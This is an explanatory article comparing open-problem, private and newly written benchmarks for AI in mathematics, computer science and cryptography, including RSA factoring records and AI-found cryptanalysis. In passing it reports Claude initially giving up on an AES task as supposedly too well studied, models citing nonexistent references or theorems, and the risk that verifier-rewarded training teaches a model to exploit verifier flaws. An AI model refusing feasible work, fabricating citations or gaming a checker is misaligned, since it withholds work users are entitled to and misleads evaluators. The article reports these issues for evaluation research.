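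The newer model's proof would still be a new result, and using published methods isn't cheating, but the comparison between the models would be unfair. An evaluator could check this by giving the older model the paper on problem 1196 and running it again on problem 1217. If it succeeded, the difference between the models' results came from the available literature.

To guard against this kind of overlap, Yao and colleagues group problems that share a solution paper, a public release or a source, and recommend reporting each group together. For example, one paper solved both problems 987 and 990, and seven of the 110 problems come from OpenAI's August release. But these groups mostly depend on knowing the solutions. For problems that are still open, like the Sidon-set conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, nobody knows which ones a single new idea would solve.

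### Running out of good problems

If benchmark makers have to retire or filter out every solved problem, they need a steady supply of new ones. In a series of posts on 8 September 2026, Tao warned that good open problems are being "mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce.

Useful unsolved problems can be scarce even though anyone can invent as many unsolved problems as they like. Tao compares this to a country short of drinking water but surrounded by ocean. His example of an invented problem is finding the digit of pi in position 10^(10^10). Most such problems are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from, or have no connection to anything else.

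The benchmark OEIS Open draws on a large supply of conjectures, but Adamczewski describes them as "of uncertain mathematical significance". A benchmark maker who ran out of good problems could use questions like these, or even less interesting ones, but the solutions would add less to mathematics.

There are no good figures on how fast mathematicians pose worthwhile new problems. Of the 3,389 dated records in the OpenFrontiers collection, 878 are from the 2020s, or about 130 a year. If the undated records follow the same pattern, the total is around 460 a year. OpenAI's October release alone contained about 234 full solutions. The comparison is crude because the collection includes duplicates and misses many problems, but it is consistent with Tao's warning.

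Tao thinks new problems are also becoming harder to find. Mathematicians used to recognise a promising problem partly by its difficulty, which put it just beyond the reach of existing methods. AI tools have "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas, and no clear boundary has appeared between the problems AI can solve and those it can't. Tao blames this partly on how quickly the technology changes and partly on AI companies, which refuse to disclose their negative results.

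Tao now considers identifying a promising problem to be the scarce resource. He writes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. He fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising research directions to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science. Benchmarks like Epoch AI's would also lose their supply of problems, because they depend on mathematicians to propose them.

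## Unsolved problems in computer science and cryptography

Tao's warning about the supply of good problems concerns mathematics. In other fields, how much we know about the difficulty of unsolved problems varies a great deal. Nobody has measured how hard the questions in UQ are. If someone makes a large number by multiplying two primes, anyone can estimate in advance how much computing it will take to find the primes. New cryptographic standards fall in between, because experts spend years publicly trying to break them before anyone relies on them.

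### Unanswered questions on Stack Exchange

Nie and colleagues cut their pool of three million questions, which came from 80 Stack Exchange sites, to 500 in three steps:

1. Fixed rules removed almost 99% of them. Besides having gone two years without an answer, a question had to rank in the top tenth of its site's unanswered questions by votes. It also needed a minimum number of views (200 to 2,000, depending on the site) and of net upvotes (5 to 75). This left 33,916 questions.
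2. Language models then filtered the rest. One model, such as GPT-4o, tried to answer each question, and a second, such as o4-mini, judged the result. A question stayed if the second model found it clear, objective and solvable in principle, gave the attempted answer at most a 40% chance of being right, and gave an expert at most a 70% chance of solving it. This left 7,685.
3. Human reviewers discarded duplicates and questions that were off-topic or nearly trivial, and chose the final 500.

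Most of the 500 questions are about science or mathematics. One is to find the largest possible volume of a polyhedron whose edges have a total length of 1. In some of the science fiction questions, someone wants the title of a book they only half remember.

To screen answers without an answer key, Nie and colleagues built validators, which are sets of prompts that make a language model look for faults. In the main validator, the model first guesses the question from the answer and compares it with the real question, then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It goes through each stage three times, and a single unfavourable verdict rejects the answer.

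The validators were tested on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which does have an answer key. About 13% of the answers were right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when simply asked to judge them, accepted nearly 90%, and only 13% of those were right, so its approval gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. Of the answers the main validator accepted, 31% were right, but it rejected about two thirds of the right answers. Of those the best version accepted, 40% were right, but it rejected three quarters of the right answers.

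For 144 of the 500 questions in UQ, at least one of eight models gave an answer that passed the main validator. People checked 91 of these questions and confirmed answers to ten, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist.

The drop from 31% to 11% could have happened even if the validator worked as well on UQ as in the trial, where it passed about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. Suppose only 4% of the answers to a harder set of questions are right. Right answers that pass will then make up 1.4% of all answers, and wrong answers that pass will make up 10.8%, so only about 11% of the passing answers will be right. People therefore have to do more of the checking as the questions get harder.

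The number of questions the models solved is therefore uncertain. The ten answers known to be right cover 2% of the 500 questions. If the answers to all 53 unchecked questions were also right, the total would be 63, or about 13%. The validator may also have rejected other right answers. Nie and colleagues note that reviewers found it easier to show that an answer was wrong than that it was right, so the checked answers were probably worse than the rest.

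In June 2026 the leaderboard on UQ's website still listed ten solved questions. GPT-5, the newest well-known model on it, had passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other system, but had no confirmed answers. The leaderboard doesn't show how many of those 88 answers anyone had checked, so the lack of confirmed answers may reflect a shortage of volunteers more than GPT-5's ability.

### Hard, unclear or unread

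A question can go unanswered because it is hard, because nobody can tell what it means, or because the few people who could answer it never saw it. UQ's filters handle some of these causes better than others. The minimum number of views is meant to exclude unread questions, but 200 views in two years is about one every three or four days, and people who view a question may not try to answer it. Votes show that people want an answer, but not that anyone has tried to find one.

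Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be open only because they have received little attention, and that others were hard only because they once required a long web search. For example, someone who has read the half-remembered book can identify it at once, and a model with a good search tool might too, without any reasoning that would help with the polyhedron question.

The clarity filter and the estimate of whether an expert could solve the question both rely on a model's opinion. The average estimate fell from 78% to 32% in the second step, but that step removed every question with an estimate above 70%, so the average would have fallen even if the estimates were inaccurate. The other measure of difficulty is better supported because a model tried each question, but it shows only that the questions were hard for GPT-4o, not that they are hard for people.

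The 25 questions with the strongest engagement are the most likely to be hard. Four answers to them passed the validator, and people checked three of these and found all three wrong. Three answers are too few to show much, but the result fits the effort model, in which the easy questions are the first to be solved when many people look at them.

### RSA numbers and their estimated difficulty

In 1991, RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The contest ended long ago, but people still work on the numbers because the widely used RSA encryption system depends on factoring being hard. Finding that 3,233 is 53 × 61 takes some trial and error, but checking it takes one multiplication. The same check works for numbers with hundreds of digits.

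These numbers avoid several weaknesses of other open problems. Each one certainly has a solution, because somebody made it by multiplying two primes. No paper already contains that solution under another name, and a solver can't pass the check by misreading the question.

The difficulty is also unusually easy to estimate. For numbers this large, the best method that has been used in practice is an algorithm called the number field sieve. The work it needs to factor a number N grows roughly as

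exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) means e to the power x. The formula ignores smaller terms and practical limits such as memory, so it is more useful for comparing numbers of similar size than for predicting a bill. The table applies it to the recent records. Some names count decimal digits and others count bits (binary digits), so RSA-896 is only slightly larger than RSA-270.

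| Number | Bits | Factored | Estimated work (RSA-250 = 1) | Computing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 1 | 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | 2.6 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | 6.7 | About 30 GPU-years |
| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | 6.5 | – |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | No | 200 | – |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | No | About 200 billion | – |

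The dates and most of the computing figures come from *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the records. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) gives the same figure for the 2020 computation. A GPU is a chip that performs many calculations in parallel, and AI companies own large numbers of them.

The formula agrees fairly well with an estimate by Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250. He said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing. For RSA-896, the formula gives 2.6 times the computing of RSA-260. The reported ratio was 2.2, though the two teams may have used different GPUs.

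The estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor keys of that size, so the 200 in the table may already be too high. The records also cover only public attempts, and someone who could factor much larger numbers might have good reason to keep it secret.

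### AI engineering and idle GPUs

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260 without explaining how he had found it. The factors would be the same whether or not he had used AI, and Scientific American reported that he seemingly had not. Lu's technical account, published on 9 September, corrected that report.

kjfriedo summarises the account in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu used the number field sieve and an optimised version of CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind the RSA-250 record. Cognition's Devin coding agents helped him move the heaviest calculations to GPUs, tune the settings and organise the runs. The computation would have cost about $414,000 at the prices Lu assumed. He stressed that it involved no new mathematical attack on RSA.

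Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again 16 days after Lu. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives the two primes and credits Claude. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs and that the job took ten days. Lu's account came out ten days before Weis finished, so Weis may have been able to learn from it.

The AI systems contributed engineering. Lu estimates that the practical cost of sieving, which took more than three quarters of his computing time, fell about tenfold compared with the best publicly known methods. If agents did much of the engineering behind that saving, they can handle specialised code that few programmers understand. But the saving came from both better code and different chips, and Lu already had experience, having found a factor of a number with more than 25 million digits in 2019.

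Hardware explains a large part of the records. RSA-260 would have needed about 7,000 core-years with the 2020 software, according to the formula. The RSA-250 team had used tens of thousands of machines for a few months, so a somewhat larger version of that effort could have factored RSA-260 without AI. Thomé called the result "certainly feasible". The record probably stood for six years partly because nobody with enough computers wanted to break it.

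Weis had up to 2,048 GPUs, which *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes as idle. Few universities could spare that many for ten days. Someone with eight GPUs would have gotten equally good code from the same model but would not have set a record, because the 30 GPU-years of work would have taken nearly four years.

The size of the largest factored number is therefore a poor measure of an AI system. A better test would give several systems the original CADO-NFS code, the same GPU and the same budget, and measure how much sieving each system's version of the code does per hour. A team of programmers without AI could take the same test, which would show how much the agents added.

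The difficulty estimate can also help show whether a factorization used a new method. RSA-260 and RSA-896 took about as much computation as one would expect from a known algorithm running on fast chips. If someone factored RSA-2048 with a few thousand GPU-years, the estimate would be too high by a factor of hundreds of millions, far more than better engineering could plausibly explain. As with Epoch AI's factoring problem, the primes alone would then be strong evidence of a new mathematical idea. SciTechDaily quotes Nadia Heninger, another member of the RSA-250 team, as saying that researchers need regular factoring records to update recommendations for key sizes.

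### HAWK and two years of expert review

No formula can tell us how hard it is to find a flaw in a new cryptographic scheme, but we can know how much scrutiny the scheme has survived. HAWK is a system for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. An international team that includes Léo Ducas designed it to resist quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

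Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a small version of the scheme, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June.

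The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who ran it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in HAWK's branch of cryptography. He or she mostly gave Claude advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Claude had access to the published literature. Earlier research had identified a kind of weakness that would allow an attack, but had not determined whether HAWK had it.

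HAWK's two years of review are better evidence of prior effort than we have for almost any Erdős problem, because the reviewers knew exactly which scheme to examine and were trying to find flaws in it. But Anthropic doesn't say how many cryptographers worked on HAWK or how many approaches they tried. Reviews of that length also miss flaws fairly often. Several schemes in NIST's earlier competition turned out to be insecure, and researchers broke one of them, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

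Anthropic's second result concerns AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, which has been in use since 2001 and studied much more heavily than the first target. Claude made the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far too slow to carry out and does not work on the full cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by a cryptography blogger, calls the two findings "very different in quality". The less-studied target saw the bigger gain, as the effort model predicts, but two targets that Anthropic picked itself can't establish a pattern.

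AES also shows that a problem's reputation can affect how a model attempts it. In the first runs Claude gave up, saying that AES was too well studied for anything easy to be left. It made progress only after a researcher told it that models tend to assume the task is impossible and don't try. If other models behave like this, they will fail more often on famous problems than their ability warrants, and an evaluator who uses one neutral prompt will attribute some failures to the problem's difficulty when the cause was reluctance.

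The HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES attack. It runs from start to finish on a computer, so people can test whether it recovers a randomly chosen key. Nobody can run the AES attack, so two researchers had to work through the argument, and they needed nearly a month to become confident in a method that Claude had found in a week.

Anthropic calls these the strongest attacks it had found so far, so it chose them from a larger set. It also reports gains of less than tenfold against three other algorithms, but not how many targets it tried without finding any improvement. *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost* lists HAWK as one of nine candidates left in the competition. We can't calculate a success rate without knowing whether Claude also looked for attacks on the other eight. Anthropic and three universities have since built CryptanalysisBench, which could provide such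 a rate because it gives models a fixed collection of ciphers to attack.

### P versus NP and questions about all algorithms

A proposed factorization is easy to check, but finding one seems hard. P versus NP, the most famous open question in theoretical computer science, is the question of whether such a gap can exist. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. If P equals NP, factoring has a fast algorithm. It might have one even if they differ, because factoring may not be among the hardest problems in NP.

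P versus NP is still open, but AI has settled a related question. Eisele reports that in November 2026 a research version of Claude found a proof separating VP from VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both have n! terms when written out in full. The determinant has a well-known shortcut that takes about n³ steps. The permanent is one of the hardest polynomials in VNP, so the separation means no comparable shortcut exists for it.

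Like the Erdős–Sós conjecture, this result covers infinitely many cases, so checking it takes a proof in Lean or a human referee instead of a verifier program. For P versus NP, the kind of checking needed depends on the answer. Someone who found a practical algorithm for the hardest problems in NP, which would mean that P equals NP, could demonstrate it by factoring RSA-2048, and one multiplication would convince almost everyone. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, which only a proof can establish.

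A test based on factoring records would also miss theoretical progress on factoring. In November 2026, Google Research published six mathematics papers written by AI. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, explained that the papers prove the number field sieve's running time without the unproven assumptions that earlier analyses needed. The papers contain no faster algorithm, so they don't make RSA numbers easier to factor.

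Researchers have proved that some approaches to P versus NP must fail. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that an argument can't settle the question if it would work equally well for computers that get instant answers to a fixed set of questions, whatever that set is. That rules out many of the field's standard methods, and later researchers have ruled out others. Few open problems have such precise results about what doesn't work. Referees can use these results as a quick first test of an AI-written proof, since an argument that relies only on the excluded methods must contain a mistake.

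## Comparison with private benchmarks whose answers are kept secret

Like the RSA numbers, the questions in a private benchmark have answers that their makers already know. The makers keep those answers, and usually most of the questions, from the public and from AI developers.

Private benchmarks have known answers, so a program can grade a model's response in seconds. A failure is evidence about the model because the question is known to have an answer, and the people who solved it can say roughly how hard it was. Every new model can take the same test, even after earlier models have solved some of its questions, so scores stay comparable as long as the answers are correct and stay secret.

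### FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 4

Epoch AI uses the name FrontierMath both for its sets of unsolved problems and for Tiers 1–4, a benchmark of questions that mathematicians wrote and know the answers to. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate student level, and Tier 4 as research-level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

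The model can reason and run code for up to a million tokens. It then submits a short Python program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing.

Nobody has to read the model's reasoning, so the test is easy to repeat. But a model can sometimes guess an answer or reach it by a shortcut. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zürich makes this criticism in *IMProofBench*, the plan for a rival benchmark. He adds that questions with short answers underrepresent abstract fields such as set theory and logic, which often don't produce numbers. The grading method therefore restricts the choice of problems, much as verifiers do for open problems.

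### What OpenAI could see

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while other models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that its contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing this until the o3 announcement. A contractor complained that the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement, and Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

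Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 questions for the benchmark. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI was still putting that set together when OpenAI announced the o3 score, so it could not yet use the set to check the result.

A company with this kind of access could train a model on the solutions. It could also run the test repeatedly during development and keep whichever design scored best, which would be harder to detect because no answers would enter the training data. Schmitt cites OpenAI's use of FrontierMath as an example of such tuning. OpenAI denied training o1 or o3 on the problems or using them to guide the models' development.

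A holdout set can test for an unfair advantage, since a model that gained from access should do worse on questions whose solutions its developer never had. But 50 questions can reveal only a large gap. If a model scores about 50% overall, its scores on the 50 held-out questions and the other 250 would have to differ by about 15 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Questions can also leak through the test itself. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an examiner has to send the questions there, and a company that kept them could ask its own mathematicians for the answers. Schmitt's plan therefore relies on zero data retention agreements, under which a company deletes each question after processing it. The plan also adds a distinctive string of text to the files, which could later show whether they ended up in training data. Outsiders can't easily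 confirm that a company has deleted anything, and the risk of a leak grows with every new model tested.

Epoch AI sells the verifiers for its benchmark of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, to anyone, and uses the money to help pay the mathematicians who write the problems. By July 2026 only OpenAI had bought access. Unlike the earlier benchmark, this one belongs entirely to Epoch AI.

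A verifier contains no solution to memorise, so OpenAI still has to find the matrix or the algorithm. But OpenAI can make as many private attempts as it likes, and it could train a model by rewarding every pass. A real solution found that way would be just as valuable to mathematics, but comparing OpenAI's results with those of companies that lack the verifiers would be unfair. The training might also teach the model to exploit a flaw in the verifier.

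### Errors in 42% of the problems

A secret answer key can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. In June, after human review, it released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

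That left 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Only 12 are public, so outsiders can look for mistakes in fewer than 4% of the set. Schmitt had written in 2025 that typically 5% to 10% of the answers in machine-learning benchmarks are wrong. FrontierMath's rate was probably higher, partly because its questions are so hard. Few people can check a problem that takes an expert days to solve, and most of those who can were not allowed to see it.

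If a third of the problems had errors that prevented a correct solution from earning the point, a model that solved everything correctly would have scored 67%. Someone watching scores level off at 60% might have concluded that AI was reaching its limits.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised every model's score and left the rankings broadly similar. The old scores were therefore too low, but still a reasonable guide to which models were better.

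Errors in the answer key can help detect leaks. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key has either made the same mistake as the question's author or had access to the key, so an unusual number of such matches would suggest a leak.

Open-problem benchmarks have no answer key, though a faulty verifier or a mistranslated Lean statement does the same kind of damage as an incorrect key. But anyone can check a published Lean statement for mistakes, and people trying to solve the problem have a good reason to do so.

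### Reaching the top of the scale

Models soon came close to a perfect score on FrontierMath, reaching 94% by September, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

A model that scores 94% on a set of about 300 problems leaves about 18 unsolved, and some of those may contain errors that the audit missed. Models that scored 93% and 95% would differ by only about six problems. In the same month, the best score on Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős was 3%.

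A private benchmark can only contain questions its authors can answer, so it can't measure how far a model has gone beyond them. But it is easy to tell when models have answered nearly all of its questions. An unknown share of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems may be unsolvable, so a model could reach the highest possible score without anyone realising it.

### First Proof's unpublished solutions

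The mathematicians who run First Proof use each set of unpublished results only once, so they don't have to keep the solutions secret for years.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its first ten questions in February and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system. The organisers did not formally grade the results and could not confirm that the systems had worked without human help.

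For the second batch, the organisers ran the test themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, and nobody could intervene once it started. Three of the four systems were harnesses, software that calls a model many times and checks and combines its answers. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt for each problem.

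| System | Team | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zürich and Aarhus University | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | University of California, Los Angeles | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton University | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but no single system solved seven.

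Technical faults affected two of the scores. Errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all the others, so Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed it too. This is presumably why *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as "six or seven". Timeouts also corrupted part of Momus's run, so its single pass is weak evidence about Gemini.

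The organisers accepted only systems built on models the public could use, which excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The results may therefore understate what the leading companies' systems could do at the time.

### How the referees graded the proofs

Thirty mathematicians graded the second batch, most of them over two days at Harvard. Each solution carried an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written it. The referees were anonymous in the published reports, though one revealed their identity by complaining that a list of cited papers omitted "mine".

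Two or three referees read each solution and put it in one of four categories: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The editors then made a single decision, and either of the top two categories counted as a pass. A proof with an error needed only minor revisions if the referees judged that a specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof had to be rated at least "minor revisions", however badly written it was.

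The referees were not told which AI system wrote each solution, so this could not bias them unless they recognised a system's style. They did know that all the solutions came from AI, which may have made them stricter or more lenient than they would be with a human author. Mixing in some human proofs would have tested for that.

Specialists caught errors that others might have missed. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily deduced the required result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, the same model cited a result as true everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

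But specialists don't always agree. To build a test of automatic proof checkers, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) discarded one system's solutions because they contained so many errors, then kept only the remaining solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of roughly 30. Some disagreements didn't affect the score. For example, one referee considered ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, but both verdicts count as passes.

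### Known difficulty and unfamiliar ideas

First Proof asked contributors to state in advance how novel and difficult their problems were. Five of them reported how long they, or the group they had worked with, had spent:

| Problem | Time the contributors reported | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
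| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

The problem that took people months was easier for the AI systems than the one that took Guth about two weeks of part-time work. Five problems are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a problem's difficulty for a model can't be inferred from its difficulty for people alone. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or the ideas they needed.

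Problem 2 was very close to published work. A paper Möbius band is a strip of paper joined into a loop with a half twist. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth one that doesn't pass through itself must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He didn't want anyone to be able to simply quote this theorem, so for First Proof he asked about a related kind of map that stretches and squeezes triangles. He expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof to solve the problem fairly quickly, and thought that someone who didn't know it might need years.

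Three systems passed by recognising that Schwartz's published proof was relevant and adapting it to the new setting. This skill is useful in research, but it shows less originality than Schwartz would have needed in the 1970s, when the original conjecture was new.

A problem with a known solution can still lead to new mathematics. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5 differed from the contributors' proof and established a stronger result along the way. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

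The referees passed ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 3 as correct and new, although neither the system nor the contributors had a complete answer. Suppose some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which the kept weights add up to at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The contributors had proved that this holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it holds up to 1/3, which may be as hard to prove as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

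### Short proofs that somebody has already found

Each problem in First Proof's second batch needed a complete written solution of at most eight pages. The page limit keeps the refereeing manageable, but it excludes work that requires a long argument or a new theory. Requiring a solution also means that a person had already solved every problem, so the batch excludes the many questions that mathematicians try and give up on.

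A score of 90% would therefore not mean that a system could solve 90% of the problems in a mathematician's notebook. The headline of Castelvecchi's report, that humans outperformed AI, has a similar weakness. Humans were credited with ten out of ten because the organisers had asked for problems that people had already solved. No mathematician took the test, and probably nobody could have solved problems from ten fields in 24 hours.

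The organisers also screened problems by testing them on AI models. In April 2026 the contributors gave their candidates to versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* puts the number of candidates at around 20. The contributors dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. None of these models solved any of the final ten.

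Screening makes the test harder than an ordinary sample of research questions, though dropping two problems can't have changed the difficulty much. Screening could also favour some systems. It didn't use ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI didn't offer that model with zero data retention, while Momus relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems in short attempts.

### The third batch

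In October 2026 First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems, with solutions of up to 12 pages. This time, thirty referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *From Solvers to Research* counts a solution as passing if its average correctness score was at least 0.5, which allows for small, easily repaired errors. The base models in the table come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), and the costs come from its press release, which gives them for only three systems.

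| System | Main base model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | – |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

Every problem was solvable by at least one system. MerLean did worse than GPT-6 Astra did on its own, so a harness doesn't always help.

Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run. All of Humanize's submissions contained major errors, and the referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. However, this was a single run with one harness, so the test doesn't separate the quality of Kimi K3 from that of the software around it.

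An incorrect proof could now receive a negative score, while a blank answer received zero. If a wrong proof loses as much as a correct one gains, a system should answer only when it thinks its proof is more likely right than wrong. First Proof's chart of the results shows that Siege, which Anthropic supplied, submitted nothing for some of the ten problems. The number of problems passed doesn't distinguish these blanks from wrong proofs.

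Correct proofs often had inadequate citations or poor exposition. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

OpenAI's entry went from five passes in the second batch to seven in the third, but two more passes out of ten could easily be chance. If two equally good systems each tried ten problems and passed 12 in total, the split would be at least as uneven as 7 to 5 about 65% of the time. The problems and the scoring also changed between batches, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two batches into one success rate. Other evidence suggests that the models did improve, but First Proof alone can't measure by how much.

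Organisers could measure it by giving the new problems to both an old model and its successor. The old problems are much less useful for this because First Proof publishes everything after each round, including the human solutions, which newer models can learn. Publication does let outsiders check the grading, which they can't do with FrontierMath's private questions.

First Proof has also received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the organisers do not use money from AI companies to pay the editors or directors. Contributors to the second batch had to promise not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. Tao, who helped lead the team behind the Moonshot Harness, describes the project as an independent assessment.

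### Keeping refereed problems private

Schmitt's IMProofBench combines refereed proofs with long-term secrecy. Each problem requires a proof, which people grade, and includes related questions with short answers that a program can check. In one example, the main task is to find a formula for the number of certain graphs, and the short questions require its values at 3, 8 and 1,000. If nobody has time to read the proofs, the short answers still give a rough score.

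Human grading could also reveal mistakes in the answer key, because a correct proof may convince the grader that the official solution is wrong. FrontierMath's automatic comparison gives a correct answer zero whenever the key is wrong. Because the problems stay private, new models can take the same test, but someone has to read their proofs each time. Schmitt also planned to let contributors withdraw a question if it led to research they wanted to publish.

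### Choosing a test

An open-problem benchmark is the best way to test whether AI can do something that nobody has done before. A single confirmed solution would show that it can, even if most of the remaining problems turn out to be impossible. A private benchmark is more useful for testing whether this year's model is better than last year's, because both models can attempt the same questions and every question should have an answer.

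A mathematician who wants to know whether a current system could prove a lemma for a paper will learn most from a newly written benchmark such as First Proof. Its problems come from real research, and its referees judge whole proofs.

| | Open-problem benchmark | Private benchmark | Newly written benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | No complete solution to copy until someone publishes one, if the problem is really open | Low only while the questions and answers stay secret | No published solution during the test, but similar proofs may exist |
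| Solvability | Often unknown | Known, unless the question or key is wrong | Known, though a contributor may have only a partial answer |
| Known difficulty | Guesswork based on earlier attempts | Estimates by authors and reviewers | Contributors' reports of their own effort |
| Grading cost | Low with a verifier or Lean, high for prose proofs | Very low for short answers, high for proofs | High, with about 30 referees for each batch |
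| Repeatability | Declines as people and AI solve the problems | High while the secret lasts | Low, since each batch is for one round |
| Saturation | Can be hard to recognise if some problems are unsolvable | Easy to recognise, and fast in FrontierMath's case | New batches can be harder, but their scores are not directly comparable |
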